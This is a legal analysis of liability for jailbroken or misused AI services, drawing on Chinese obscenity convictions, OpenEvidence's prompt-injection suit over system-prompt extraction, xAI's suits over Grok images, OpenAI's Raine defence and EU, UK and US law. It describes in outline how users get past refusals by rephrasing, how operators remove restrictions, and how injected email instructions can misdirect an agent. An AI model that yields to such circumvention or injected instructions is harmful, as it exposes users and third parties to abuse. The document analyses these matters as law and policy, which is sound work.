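Police arrested the two developers in April 2024 after a user reported the app. In September 2025 a district court convicted them of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. They appealed. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that the appeal court adjourned its first hearing in January to wait for expert opinions on the technology. On December 3, 2026, the court upheld both sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material.

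That change followed a long disagreement over what the developers had done. Liu Siwei reports in the *Beijing News* (2026) that police had detained one of them for producing obscene material, while prosecutors charged both with disseminating it. Neither term fits easily, since the developers never wrote the offending sentences and each chat was a private exchange between one user and a model. The final verdict covers both production and dissemination, but neither newspaper gives the court's reasons.

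In a similar case in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, a former programmer at a large games company and five others jailbroke a model and sold sexual chats and images through an overseas platform, according to *Legal Daily*'s report on the Yuyao case (2026). The service generated more than 370,000 still images and took in $24,000. The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had real control over what the model produced. It treated the defendants as the producers and gave them sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. Nobody appealed, so the judgment is final.

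This reasoning conflicts with the usual contract, which makes the user responsible for the output. It is persuasive for a business that has removed a model's restrictions in advance, because its customers can get what the service advertises without bypassing anything. The court's test would be harder to apply to a general chatbot whose provider tried to block such content and whose user bypassed the block.

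The convictions also depend on China's ban on obscene material. In a country where sexual text for adults is legal, the same system prompt might break only the model provider's terms. The provider could close the operator's account, but the operator could look for a more permissive provider.

### Extracting a rival's instructions

OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in Massachusetts in February 2025. It alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injection attacks to obtain trade secrets and build a copycat product. The main target was the system prompt, which OpenEvidence considered one of its most valuable assets. OpenEvidence also sued for computer fraud, circumvention of copyright protections, breach of contract and unfair competition.

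Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case in June. According to Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*, it argued that it had obtained nothing and had only done the kind of testing competitors normally do. It also argued, JD Supra reports, that prompting a publicly available tool is lawful reverse engineering. The law firm Steptoe describes another argument, that the system prompt could not be secret if any member of the public could ask the assistant for it. This argument is weaker if Pathway got in with stolen medical credentials, as OpenEvidence alleged, because the public would not have had them.

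No court decided who was right. In August, OpenEvidence amended its complaint to drop the trade secret and copyright claims but kept the contract claim. The same month, Doximity, which OpenEvidence was suing over similar allegations, announced its purchase of Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit in October, keeping the right to sue again, and planned to pursue its allegations in the Doximity case. The latest step listed in Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* is Doximity's September 2025 request for dismissal. OpenEvidence settled a similar suit, based on its terms of service, against Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

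The contract claim probably lasted longer because it doesn't require OpenEvidence to prove the hardest points, which are that the system prompt was secret and that prompt injection is an improper way to learn a secret. OpenEvidence would have to show that Pathway had accepted its terms and broken them. It would also have difficulty proving a large loss if Pathway really obtained nothing. A company that sues over such terms may also have to defend its own conduct. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reports that Pathway accused OpenEvidence of opening accounts on Pathway's platform under false pretences to test it.

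### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Speed | Reach across borders | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts or cancelling keys | As soon as the provider knows which ones to close | Worldwide, but only on the provider's own service | The provider's own records |
| Suing for breach of contract | OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway ended after eight months without a ruling | Depends on finding a defendant whom a court can order to pay | Acceptance of the terms, a breach and usually a loss |
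| Suing under computer-crime law | About three weeks to Microsoft's publicly reported website seizure; no reported judgment by mid-2026 | Domains and servers in countries whose courts cooperate; the people are harder to reach | Unauthorised access and, for Microsoft's main claim, a loss of at least $5,000 |
| Criminal prosecution | 32 months from the Alien Chat arrests to the final ruling | Strong at home; abroad, police need another country's help | Proof of a crime, including an examination of what the service produced |

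Cancelling keys is fast but has to be repeated. Microsoft believes the abuse of the stolen keys would have continued past September 2024 if it had not replaced them, and that the group would probably resume with new ones. Seizing a website disrupts the business even while its owners remain anonymous or out of reach. Microsoft argued that the Virginia court had authority over the foreign defendants partly because Virginia companies run the registries for the .org and .net addresses the defendants used.

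A seller can move to a new web address, but courts can account for this. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies*, which describes Microsoft's strategy from the company's side, explains that judges have issued flexible orders to keep up with changes in technology. In some of Microsoft's other cases, a court-appointed monitor lets the company take over new domains as they appear. Microsoft has also brought its first major civil action outside the United States, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft obtains UK and US court orders to disable cybercrime infrastructure*. The action was against RedVDS, a service that rented out virtual computers for fraud.

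### Why a paying business is easier to bind

A business built on bypassing safeguards leaves more evidence than a person who bypasses them to ask one question. It has to advertise to strangers, any of whom may report it, as an Alien Chat user did. It collects payments, which investigators can trace and add up. It also sends requests to a provider continually, whereas an individual may need only a few.

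An operator with its own account has accepted the provider's terms, often under a company name, and may owe the provider an indemnity. A curious user who loses an account can open another chatbot the same evening, but the operator of an app with 24,000 paying customers has to find a new model, rewrite the app's prompts and keep the service running in the meantime. The threat of suspension should therefore influence an operator more than most individual users, as long as the provider notices what the operator's system prompt is for.

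A seller who uses stolen keys has no contract to lose, so taking payment doesn't bind them to the provider's rules, though it does make them easier to find. Storm-2139's members used aliases, but they needed a public website to reach customers, and Microsoft named four of them ten weeks after it sued.

Even severe penalties don't deter everyone. The Yuyao service brought in about $4,000 per defendant before costs, and each of the six defendants received more than three years in prison. They launched the service nine months after the Alien Chat arrests, though they may not have known about them.

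### When no provider can cut the service off

A service that runs on downloaded weights needs no account or key. Lin and colleagues found an early example in FreedomGPT, which identified its model as an uncensored one that anyone could download. The developer who released the original weights may have forbidden such uses in a licence, but can't see the conversations or switch off the copies. Most of Microsoft's claims against Storm-2139 would fail against such a service, because it would not have stolen any keys or entered Microsoft's computers.

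Other companies can still disrupt these businesses. A hosting company can shut down rented servers, a payment company can refuse to process payments, and a registry can suspend a domain. They would first have to learn what the service does, probably from a complaint, since they don't run the model or its classifiers. A seller who owns the hardware and accepts cryptocurrency depends on fewer of these companies.

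Criminal law can reach such a seller if the output is illegal. The Yuyao court asked who controlled what the model produced, and the answer is the same whether the model runs on a provider's servers or the seller's own. But a seller can also give the weights to customers, who can then keep using the model after police arrest the seller. Storm-2139's software, by contrast, needed a working key, so cancelling the keys disabled it.

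## Do courts let providers rely on their terms?

xAI is suing a user for breaking its terms, and OpenAI pointed to a teenager's breach of its terms when his family blamed ChatGPT for his death. Microsoft, however, did not sue Storm-2139 for breach of contract. Most rulings so far concern the preliminary question of whether the user accepted the terms at all.

### xAI's suit against Terry Harwood

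On July 14, 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood in a federal court in Texas. It alleges that he used Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images without the subjects' knowledge or consent, and that he made child sexual abuse material. He also faces criminal charges in South Carolina. The suit is apparently the first by an AI company against a user over its own system's output, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). Microsoft had earlier sued users for gaining access with stolen keys, but Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) reports no evidence that Harwood hacked Grok.

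xAI says that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities and that Grok refused his requests because they violated its content rules. He then allegedly kept submitting altered versions, which xAI calls "misleading prompts" designed to get around the safeguards. If the logs bear this out, they are strong evidence that he bypassed the safeguards deliberately.

xAI could probably prove a breach without proving a jailbreak. The rules it quotes in the complaint, which Techdirt reproduces, forbid users to undress real people or sexualise children. A user who gets such images from Grok breaks those rules with or without a trick. The alleged jailbreak matters more for deciding who is to blame, since it lets xAI argue that its safeguards were working until a determined user defeated them.

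xAI wants damages of an unspecified amount and a court order permanently barring Harwood from its platform. It can already close his accounts, but an ordinary ban does little against a man who signs up under false names. If he evaded a court order, a judge could punish him for contempt.

xAI also wants Harwood to cover its losses if his alleged victims sue it. He could object that xAI's own failings, such as weak safeguards, caused part of any loss. Courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's fault unless the contract explicitly requires it.

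Harwood had not publicly responded to the suit by mid-July, and it has no reported ruling.

### Is Grok a neutral tool?

In the complaint, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". People reason this way about other software. Few would blame the maker of a photo editor if someone used it to forge a document. The complaint opens with a post in which Elon Musk warned that people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as people who upload it. That comparison leaves out that xAI's own model makes the image.

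Critics reply that xAI allowed and promoted such images. Tech Brew notes that the company launched a "Spicy Mode" for explicit images and video in August 2025. Mike Masnick writes in Techdirt that Musk joined the trend of using Grok to put people in bikinis, had it make such a picture of himself and called the result "perfect". Fortune (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images in the 11 days to January 8, 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

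These facts are stronger evidence against xAI in other cases than in this one. A mode for sexual content does not give users permission to make abuse material, and xAI says Grok at first refused Harwood. But jailbreaking probably can't explain most of the images from that period. People suing xAI in California say that users simply typed instructions such as "Remove her clothes". Someone who gets a picture that way hasn't bypassed any safeguard, so even a complete victory over Harwood would not give xAI an answer to those claims.

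xAI's arguments also fit together badly. If Grok refuses some requests, xAI decides part of what it will produce and hasn't simply left control to the user. And if Harwood only had to keep rephrasing, the logs that prove his intent are also evidence that the safeguards were weak. Several other suits attack Grok's design directly, including two by attorneys general that Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported in November.

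### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, is suing OpenAI. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT in ways that broke its terms and had intentionally worked around its safety filters. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers say that ChatGPT pointed him to sources of support more than 100 times, but that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

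The family and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. OpenAI objects that they quoted the conversations selectively. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's account of them.

The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that the safeguards often detected danger and that ChatGPT offered help, but also that OpenAI's system repeatedly had signs of danger and kept talking to him. To weigh them, a court would need to know what ChatGPT wrote after each referral, and whether OpenAI could reasonably have ended the conversations or got a person involved.

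OpenAI's ban on bypassing protective measures fits someone in Raine's position poorly. The rule makes most sense for a user who wants to harm others or exploit the service. A suicide safeguard protects the user, and people thinking of suicide often hide it, so the safeguard's designers have to expect that some of them will get around it. Raine's age further weakens the contract, because US law generally lets minors cancel their contracts.

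As of that filing, no court had ruled on whether his alleged breach reduced OpenAI's responsibility.

### The Florida State University shooting

OpenAI has made a different argument in a Florida federal court, where a widow is suing it over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. The widow replied that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on the request to dismiss has been reported.

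OpenAI doesn't need the gunman's contract to argue about what it knew or what duty it had, because neither depends on what he agreed to. Its own monitoring may matter more, since a provider that has flagged an account and had a person review it will find it hard to argue that it could not have known. A flag alone is weaker evidence of knowledge because most flags may be false positives.

A conduct rule could even help the plaintiff slightly, because a provider that forbids people to plan violence with its chatbot evidently expects some of them to try. But expecting this of some users is very different from knowing that a particular user will attack a university.

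### What counts as accepting the terms

A provider can sue for breach only if the user accepted the contract. Courts routinely enforce clickwrap agreements, which require the user to tick a box or press a button to agree. They usually don't enforce browsewrap agreements, where the terms are merely available behind a link. Grok used something in between, a sign-in wrap, in which a notice tells people that they agree to the terms by signing up or sending a message.

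Austin Skaggs sued xAI in California over privacy, and the company wanted to move the case to Texas, as its terms require. On August 13, 2026, Beth Labson Freeman, a federal judge in San Jose, found xAI's notice of those terms inadequate. According to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* (2026), someone who has not seen the terms can still accept them if the notice was reasonably conspicuous and the person did something that clearly showed agreement.

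Grok's sign-up page had the notice in grey type at the bottom of a black screen, below a line for existing account holders. The links were white, like text that users couldn't click. On the chat screen, a large empty space separated the notice from the box where users type, and the links weren't underlined. Freeman accepted that a regular user who had chosen to open an account should expect some terms to apply, but she still ruled that Skaggs had not agreed to these terms.

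Ten weeks later, Judge Noël Wise also found the notice on Grok's sign-up page too inconspicuous. Devin Rose had sued over automatic subscription renewals, and xAI wanted to send the dispute to private arbitration. Wise denied xAI's request on October 22, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). She did not decide whether the renewals broke consumer law, according to Tech Times UK's *Grok Sued for $100 Million Over 9-Step Subscription Cancelation* (2026).

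xAI and its affiliate X have won similar disputes, though often with help from the facts. When X moved a suit by Eliza Labs to Texas in October 2025, the plaintiffs conceded that they had seen the terms. They then had to show "grave inconvenience" to escape the clause and failed, according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). In *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp. et al* (2026), the plaintiff filed no opposition.

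In a third case, *Taddeo-Waite v. X*, the plaintiff had no lawyer. The court found that a contract had formed, relying partly on blue links placed between the sign-up buttons. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thought the notice was practically invisible in the screenshot and would have ruled that X had not reasonably communicated its terms (*Twitter's TOS Formation Upheld*, 2025).

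These cases are about where and how people may sue, but a user who hasn't accepted the terms also hasn't accepted the ban on bypassing safeguards or the indemnity. If Harwood signed up through a similar page, he could argue that he had agreed to neither. He might well lose, because a judge in Texas doesn't have to follow rulings from California, and Harwood opened several accounts, so he had several chances to see the notice.

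If he won, xAI could still close his accounts, since a company generally doesn't need a contract to stop serving someone, but it would have much more trouble collecting damages or an indemnity. Rob Freund, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, thinks xAI could have avoided the dispute over its page design by making users tick a box.

### The class action over Grok's images

The dispute over assent is more complicated for people who opened their X accounts years ago. In *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), filed in San Jose on January 23, a woman sued xAI on behalf of people harmed by Grok's sexualised images. Her central claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026), is that xAI failed to build safeguards against such images.

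The case now has four plaintiffs. Three are X users who allege that Grok altered photos of them in early January. The fourth is not alleged to be an X user. She claims that her father used Grok to make abusive images from pictures of her as a child.

xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to move the case to northern Texas. X's terms had required people to sue in California until November 2024, when the company switched to Texas, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024) describes. The chosen district doesn't include Bastrop, where X has its headquarters. Goldman calls the choice a form of "judge shopping", meaning that X expects judges there to be more favourable.

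KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI said the three X users had each clicked "Got it" twice on notices about updated terms and kept using their accounts through June, which the terms treat as consent. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the company had not produced a screenshot of either sign-up screen or said which plaintiff saw which screen. One of the three opened his account in March 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to future versions.

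The lawyers also disputed that their clients had accepted terms revised during the lawsuit. If continued use counts as consent, a plaintiff can reject a revision only by leaving X. That is a heavy burden for someone who may need an account to find and report further images. xAI has a reasonable argument too, because a company can't negotiate each update with every user, and a click is better evidence of notice than silence. But a person who clicks "Got it" may mean only that they have seen the notice, especially if they are already suing the company.

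An August 11 appeals ruling, *Trimble v. Entrata*, gives the plaintiffs some support. The case concerned fees for paying rent online, and users had ticked a box to accept the terms. The court still refused to enforce the arbitration clause because the company could change its terms at any time without notice. In *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, Goldman calls a clause allowing such changes "toxic" for the whole contract. The California plaintiffs can't simply rely on the ruling, because it applied Maryland law and X says it notified its users. Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent on this issue".

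In late September, the judge refused to move or pause the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The case stays in California, but the ruling doesn't necessarily mean that no plaintiff had accepted the terms or that the mid-case revisions were invalid. A judge can refuse a transfer for other reasons, such as the public interest in where a case is heard.

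### xAI's suit against Ashley St. Clair

xAI has also used its terms against someone who says she was a victim of Grok. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York in January 2026, alleging that Grok had created sexualised images of her without her consent, some from pictures of her as a child. Fortune reports that the company countersued almost immediately, accusing her of breaking the terms by suing outside Texas. It filed this claim as a separate case before Reed O'Connor, the Texas judge who also has the Harwood case, as Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) records.

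The New York judge denied St. Clair's request for an immediate order against xAI but told the company to explain why she should not get one, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). On June 23, the court enforced the Texas clause against her. PPC Land notes that she had conceded seeing the terms, so xAI did not have to argue over page design, as it later did, unsuccessfully, against Skaggs.

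The plaintiff asked a federal appeals court to intervene. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that the New York judge refused to delay the case's transfer in the meantime because the plaintiff had not shown that she was likely to succeed. The appeal was still pending in early July.

In April, St. Clair asked O'Connor to dismiss xAI's suit against her. She called it "jurisdictional bullying" and accused the company of using the clause as a weapon against her case (Curley, 2026, *XAI's Suit Is 'Jurisdictional Bullying,' Musk Child's Mom Says*). In August, xAI asked him to let the suit proceed (Law360, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). No ruling on her request has been reported.

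xAI alleges that St. Clair breached its terms by suing in the wrong state, which has nothing to do with safeguards. Her case also shows that the same person can be both a user who accepted the terms and a victim. The contract she had accepted as a user affected where she could sue over images of herself. A woman who had never opened an account could have made the same complaint about Grok without that obstacle.

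### What a breach can and can't settle

These cases mix up three questions that need separate answers.

| Question | Where it has come up | What courts have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user break the terms? | xAI's suits against Harwood and St. Clair | No reported ruling on breach in either suit; a New York court held that the Texas clause applied to St. Clair |
| Does a breach reduce what the provider owes that user? | Raine v. OpenAI | Only argued as of November 2025 |
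| Does a breach affect a victim who never accepted the terms? | The fourth plaintiff in the Grok class action; the background to the Florida shooting case | No reported ruling; OpenAI's reported arguments in Florida don't rely on the terms |

Many US states reduce damages when the injured person was partly at fault. If a jury put a loss at $1 million and assigned the user 40% of the blame, the provider would owe $600,000. The jury would base that percentage on the user's conduct, whether or not the conduct also broke a contract, so proving a breach would not by itself reduce what the provider owes.

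Suppose two adults jailbreak an AI service with the same disguised request and suffer the same harm. One ticked a box to accept the terms, and the other signed up through a page whose notice of the terms was too faint to bind them. Only the first has broken a contract, but a jury would probably blame them about equally, since both knew from the refusals that the provider did not want to answer. The terms might add some evidence that the first user was warned. They would matter more if they limited the provider's liability, but that limit would apply whether or not the user had jailbroken the service.

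The contract is even less useful to the provider when the victim never accepted the terms. The provider can still argue that someone else's deliberate act caused the harm, and a jailbreak would be good evidence of that, but the provider could make the same argument without any terms.

The fourth plaintiff in California is in this position, since her father's acceptance of xAI's terms would not bind her.

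## When a user breaks the rules, what does the provider still owe?

A victim who never accepted a provider's terms has to rely on the general law, and so does a provider that wants to blame the user. What the provider owes depends on where the victim sues. The European Union now has a ban that requires some providers to guard against foreseeable jailbreaks, while English and American courts mostly have to apply older rules on negligence and defective products.

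### The EU's ban on sexualised images

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, bans providers from offering AI systems built to generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans them from offering a general system if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

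*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the lawmakers' reasons. Recitals don't bind courts, but courts use them to interpret the law. Recital 12 treats foreseeable ways around the safeguards as misuse that the provider must consider. It lists usage restrictions as a possible safeguard, along with abuse detection, refusal training and filters. A conduct rule can therefore help a provider's defence. But the safeguards must "demonstrably" prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, and a provider that relied on its terms alone would struggle to show that.

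The ban doesn't make a provider responsible for every jailbreak. A prompt that hundreds of people share is foreseeable and reproducible, but one that worked once, after a specialist spent days on it, may be neither. The ban also covers only images that people can get "without requiring significant technical modification", which probably excludes images from a downloaded model that someone has retrained.

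Users can also break the ban if they use a system to make such images, and recital 12 includes users who get around safeguards to do so. However, the ban applies to users only if they are "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Someone who makes such images for personal use would therefore face national criminal law, not the AI Act.

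The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect on December 2 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies. *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until January 8, so providers don't yet know how much circumvention regulators will consider foreseeable.

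### Wider European duties

For other kinds of harm, the AI Act's duties depend on the type of system. Article 9 will require providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse. Article 15 will require those systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what the system does. That seems to cover an applicant who hides an instruction to the screening software in a résumé.

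None of this applies yet, because the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 or 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. The date for stand-alone systems is December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

A general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, but the model behind it may fall under Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to test them against attacks and reduce any risks that could affect the EU as a whole. Providers owe these duties to the public, and regulators enforce them, so someone harmed by a jailbreaker can't use them directly to claim compensation.

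The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives victims a claim. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court considers its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's recitals extend this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse by a child or a distracted machine operator. A weeks-long effort to defeat a classifier would be hard to describe that way.

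The directive treats an injured bystander differently from an injured user. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the maker still owes the victim the full amount. If the injured person's own fault contributed, a court may reduce the compensation or refuse it. So a provider whose chatbot was defective could cite a jailbreak to reduce or avoid compensation to the jailbreaker, but not to a stranger he injured. It couldn't use its terms to limit what it owes either of them, because the directive doesn't let a contract exclude or limit this liability.

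The directive leaves large gaps. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not the money a bank customer loses to a fraudster's emails.

### Two rulings from Munich

Courts in Munich have twice held an AI company responsible for its system's output. In November 2025, a regional court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in its case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI had argued that users were responsible for what ChatGPT produced. The court disagreed because simple prompts were enough to make ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics, and because OpenAI had chosen the training data and run the model.

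On June 9, 2026, a Munich court ruled that Google could be liable for false claims in its AI summaries. Bhardwaj, in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, explains that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, unlike ordinary search results, which point to other people's pages.

Neither case involved a jailbreak, and both rulings were open to appeal when the court issued them. The reasoning in the lyrics case may even help a provider whose user did jailbreak the model. If a provider is responsible because a simple prompt was enough to get the output, it can argue that it is less responsible when the user needed more than a simple prompt.

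### England and Wales

On July 7, 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* deals with harm that a company did not cause deliberately. It gives English lawyers a detailed opinion to work from, though it binds no court.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer is unlikely to be liable for what a bad actor does with its AI, unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The circumstances would have to be more extreme for the developer of a general-purpose system to be liable than for the developer of a specialised one.

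The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The manufacturer presumably knows some buyers will misuse its knives. But when a criminal stabs someone, his independent decision usually breaks the chain of causation between the manufacturer and the injury.

This comparison works well for a developer that has released a model's weights and can't see what people do with them, but less well for a company that runs a chatbot. A knife maker plays no part in what happens after the sale, whereas the chatbot company's computers generate every answer, and its classifiers may already have flagged the request. The company can often prevent misuse, so an English case would probably depend on when it "should have" done so.

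The taskforce is much more willing to hold developers liable when AI acts autonomously, and considers liability for the resulting harm "highly likely" unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. An indirect prompt injection could count as either misuse or autonomous action. If an agent forwards a bookkeeper's invoices because of instructions in a stranger's email, the provider will call this misuse by a bad actor. The bookkeeper will reply that the agent acted without anyone's approval, and that providers have known about prompt injection for years.

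Victims have few other options if they can't prove carelessness. Slaughter and May note that strict liability, which requires no fault, probably matters only where AI is part of a physical product such as a household appliance. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing that limit. Victims might also argue that a developer created a "source of danger", a route discussed in A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*.

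A user who jailbreaks a model and is hurt by the result could still recover some damages. English courts can reduce damages for the injured person's own fault, but the taskforce stresses that that fault is never a complete defence.

### Asato v. xAI

The most prominent English case over an AI system's design relies mainly on privacy and data protection law, so the taskforce's views on negligence may not decide it. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, announced her claim against xAI in June 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, presents the claim as a test of whether a developer is liable for sexualised images that its users generate.

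On January 6, Asato criticised Grok's images of women. About five days later, users began asking Grok for similar images of her. One video, based on a television interview, depicted men assaulting her. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* reports her claim that the video contained details no user had requested, such as the men pulling up her clothing. If she can prove that, xAI will find it much harder to treat the video as purely the user's work.

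Her lawyers focus on Grok's system prompt, which they allege said there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and included an instruction to "assume good intent". They say Grok therefore carried out requests that other chatbots would have refused, and that xAI had also weakened earlier filters. All of these allegations could be true without anyone having jailbroken Grok.

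xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, denies liability in a defence dated October 29. According to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), the company says it removed the images that broke its terms, including a video of Asato being chloroformed. It argues that sensible viewers would recognise the remaining images as fictitious, so they can't invade her privacy. It also says it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

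The argument about prompts is accurate but incomplete, because data protection law places duties on whoever decides why and how personal data is used, and that can be more than one party. The user chose whom to humiliate, while xAI chose the training data, the system prompt and the filters. Asato replies that the company also rewrote users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from its own account, and she says the company admits this.

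The argument that the images are obviously fictitious would probably fail under the new EU ban. The test in Recital 12 is whether the person's face, voice or body looks credible, however unrealistic the scene.

Asato wants damages and an order requiring permanent technical measures to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. xAI says she isn't entitled to the order. As of November 20, no court had decided her claim. The users may be guilty of a crime, because making a non-consensual intimate image has been an offence in England since February 2026.

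### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American law has no general rule on jailbreaks. In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the provider failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Judges and lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L

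where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. A claim for a defective design is similar. In many states the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

The provider will usually answer that the user's deliberate act caused the harm. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), the legal scholar and computer scientist Peter Henderson wrote that if terrorists used elaborate prompting to get past a model's safeguards, the developer could say that they had broken the causal link. However, a user's deliberate crime doesn't always shield a careless company from liability. A landlord who ignores a broken lock can't necessarily blame the burglar, because locks exist to prevent burglary. Safeguards likewise exist because some users will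 try to misuse the model.

Courts also have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a Florida judge let product liability claims about an app's design go ahead in a case over the suicide of a 14-year-old. She declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the First Amendment. The chatbot belonged to Character Technologies, although Bhardwaj names OpenAI as the defendant. The case later settled, so no jury weighed the design.

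### Section 230 and the autonomy defence

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from liability as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". Because of it, people generally can't sue a forum over its members' posts. Whether it covers a chatbot's answers is disputed. A company might argue that its model only recombines other people's material, including the user's. Bhardwaj replies that the law was meant for third parties' posts, and that a chatbot's words come from the company's own product. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 Supreme Court case that generative AI probably falls outside the law's protection.

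A jailbreak helps the provider a little here, because the user contributes more to the result. If a user pastes in a defamatory paragraph and uses a jailbreak to make the model repeat it, the words are mostly the user's. But under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as its creator, so the user and the provider can both qualify.

Henderson noticed that a law meant to protect neutral hosts could reward a company for doing less to make its model safe. The more the company shapes its model's answers, the weaker its claim that the content came from somebody else.

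Under a 2025 California law, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new liability, and a provider can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else, such as a jailbreaker, was at fault.

Several senators from both parties went further in autumn 2026, calling for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users when someone misuses an advanced model, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that their proposal, which is not law, would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents.

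### The attorneys general's suits against Grok

State governments have meanwhile used much older consumer protection laws. On November 23, 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued xAI and related companies under their states' versions of these laws. The Next Web noted in July that when xAI was suing Terry Harwood over what Grok had made for him, it already faced suits arguing the opposite.

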